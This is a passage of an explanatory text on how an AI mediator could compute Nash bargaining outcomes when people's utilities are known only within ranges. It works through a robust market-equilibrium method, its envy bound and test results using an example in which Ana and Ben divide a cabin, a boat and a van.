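To apply this to a bargain, the AI must set everyone's utility to zero at the disagreement point and exclude any option that someone likes less than that point. The guarantee also covers the group as a whole, not each person. In this example, the geometric mean falls by 29 percent, but Ben loses half of his utility.

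### Calculating with ranges

After a brief interview with Ben, an AI may know more than his ranking but not his exact utilities. It can then calculate the bargained outcome across the whole range of plausible utilities, rather than only for its best guess.

*Robust Market Equilibria with Uncertain Preferences* (Murray, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) shows how to divide goods when each person's utilities are known only to within a range. It starts from a market in which people have budgets and prices adjust until demand equals supply. When budgets are equal, utilities are linear and money has no other use, the resulting division is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero. The paper replaces each person's utility with the lowest value that the range allows for the goods they receive, then maximises the product of these worst-case utilities. A solution always exists, and standard software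 can find it for suitable ranges.

Ana and Ben's cabin, boat and van show what this does. Ana's points are 50, 20 and 30, and the best guess for Ben's is 40, 50 and 10. Suppose the AI knows only that the cabin is worth between 30 and 50 points to Ben and that his points for the cabin and the boat add up to 90. He is going to get the boat, so the worst case for him is that he cares less about the boat and more about the cabin. If he also gets a fraction s of the cabin, the AI maximises

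(40 + 50s) × (80 − 50s), so s = 0.4

| | Ben's share of the cabin | Ana's points | Ben's points, best guess | Ben's points, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the best guess | 17.5% | 71.3 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| Using the range | 40.0% | 60.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 |

The range protects Ben against a mistake, but it gives him more of the cabin, and Ana less, only because the AI knows less about him. That would give him a reason to answer vaguely.

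Murray and colleagues also limit how much anyone can envy another person's share once the true values are known. With equal budgets, the envy is at most 2w, where w is the largest total difference between two sets of values in the person's range, so the guarantee is useful only when ranges are narrow. In the example, Ben's points for the cabin and the boat can each differ by 20, so w is 40 and the limit is 80 points out of 100.

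The method was tested on film ratings from 200 people, using markets with 50 and 500 films. Allowing for uncertainty lowered the product of utilities somewhat if the best guesses were correct. In every experiment, ignoring uncertainty lowered the product of worst-case utilities by more. But the worst case assumes that the AI is wrong about everyone in the most harmful way at once, which is unlikely.

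The AI can also use ranges to decide when to stop asking questions. In the river example, Ben gave weights of 0.5 to salmon, 0.3 to flood risk and 0.2 to cost, and the Nash solution was to widen the flood plain. If we keep his weight for cost at 0.2, the solution stays the same for any salmon weight between 0.44 and 0.67. The AI therefore doesn't need his exact weights, only whether he finds the improvement in salmon at least 1.25 times as valuable as the improvement in flood risk, and whether he finds it no more than five times as valuable. He can answer both questions with a yes or no.
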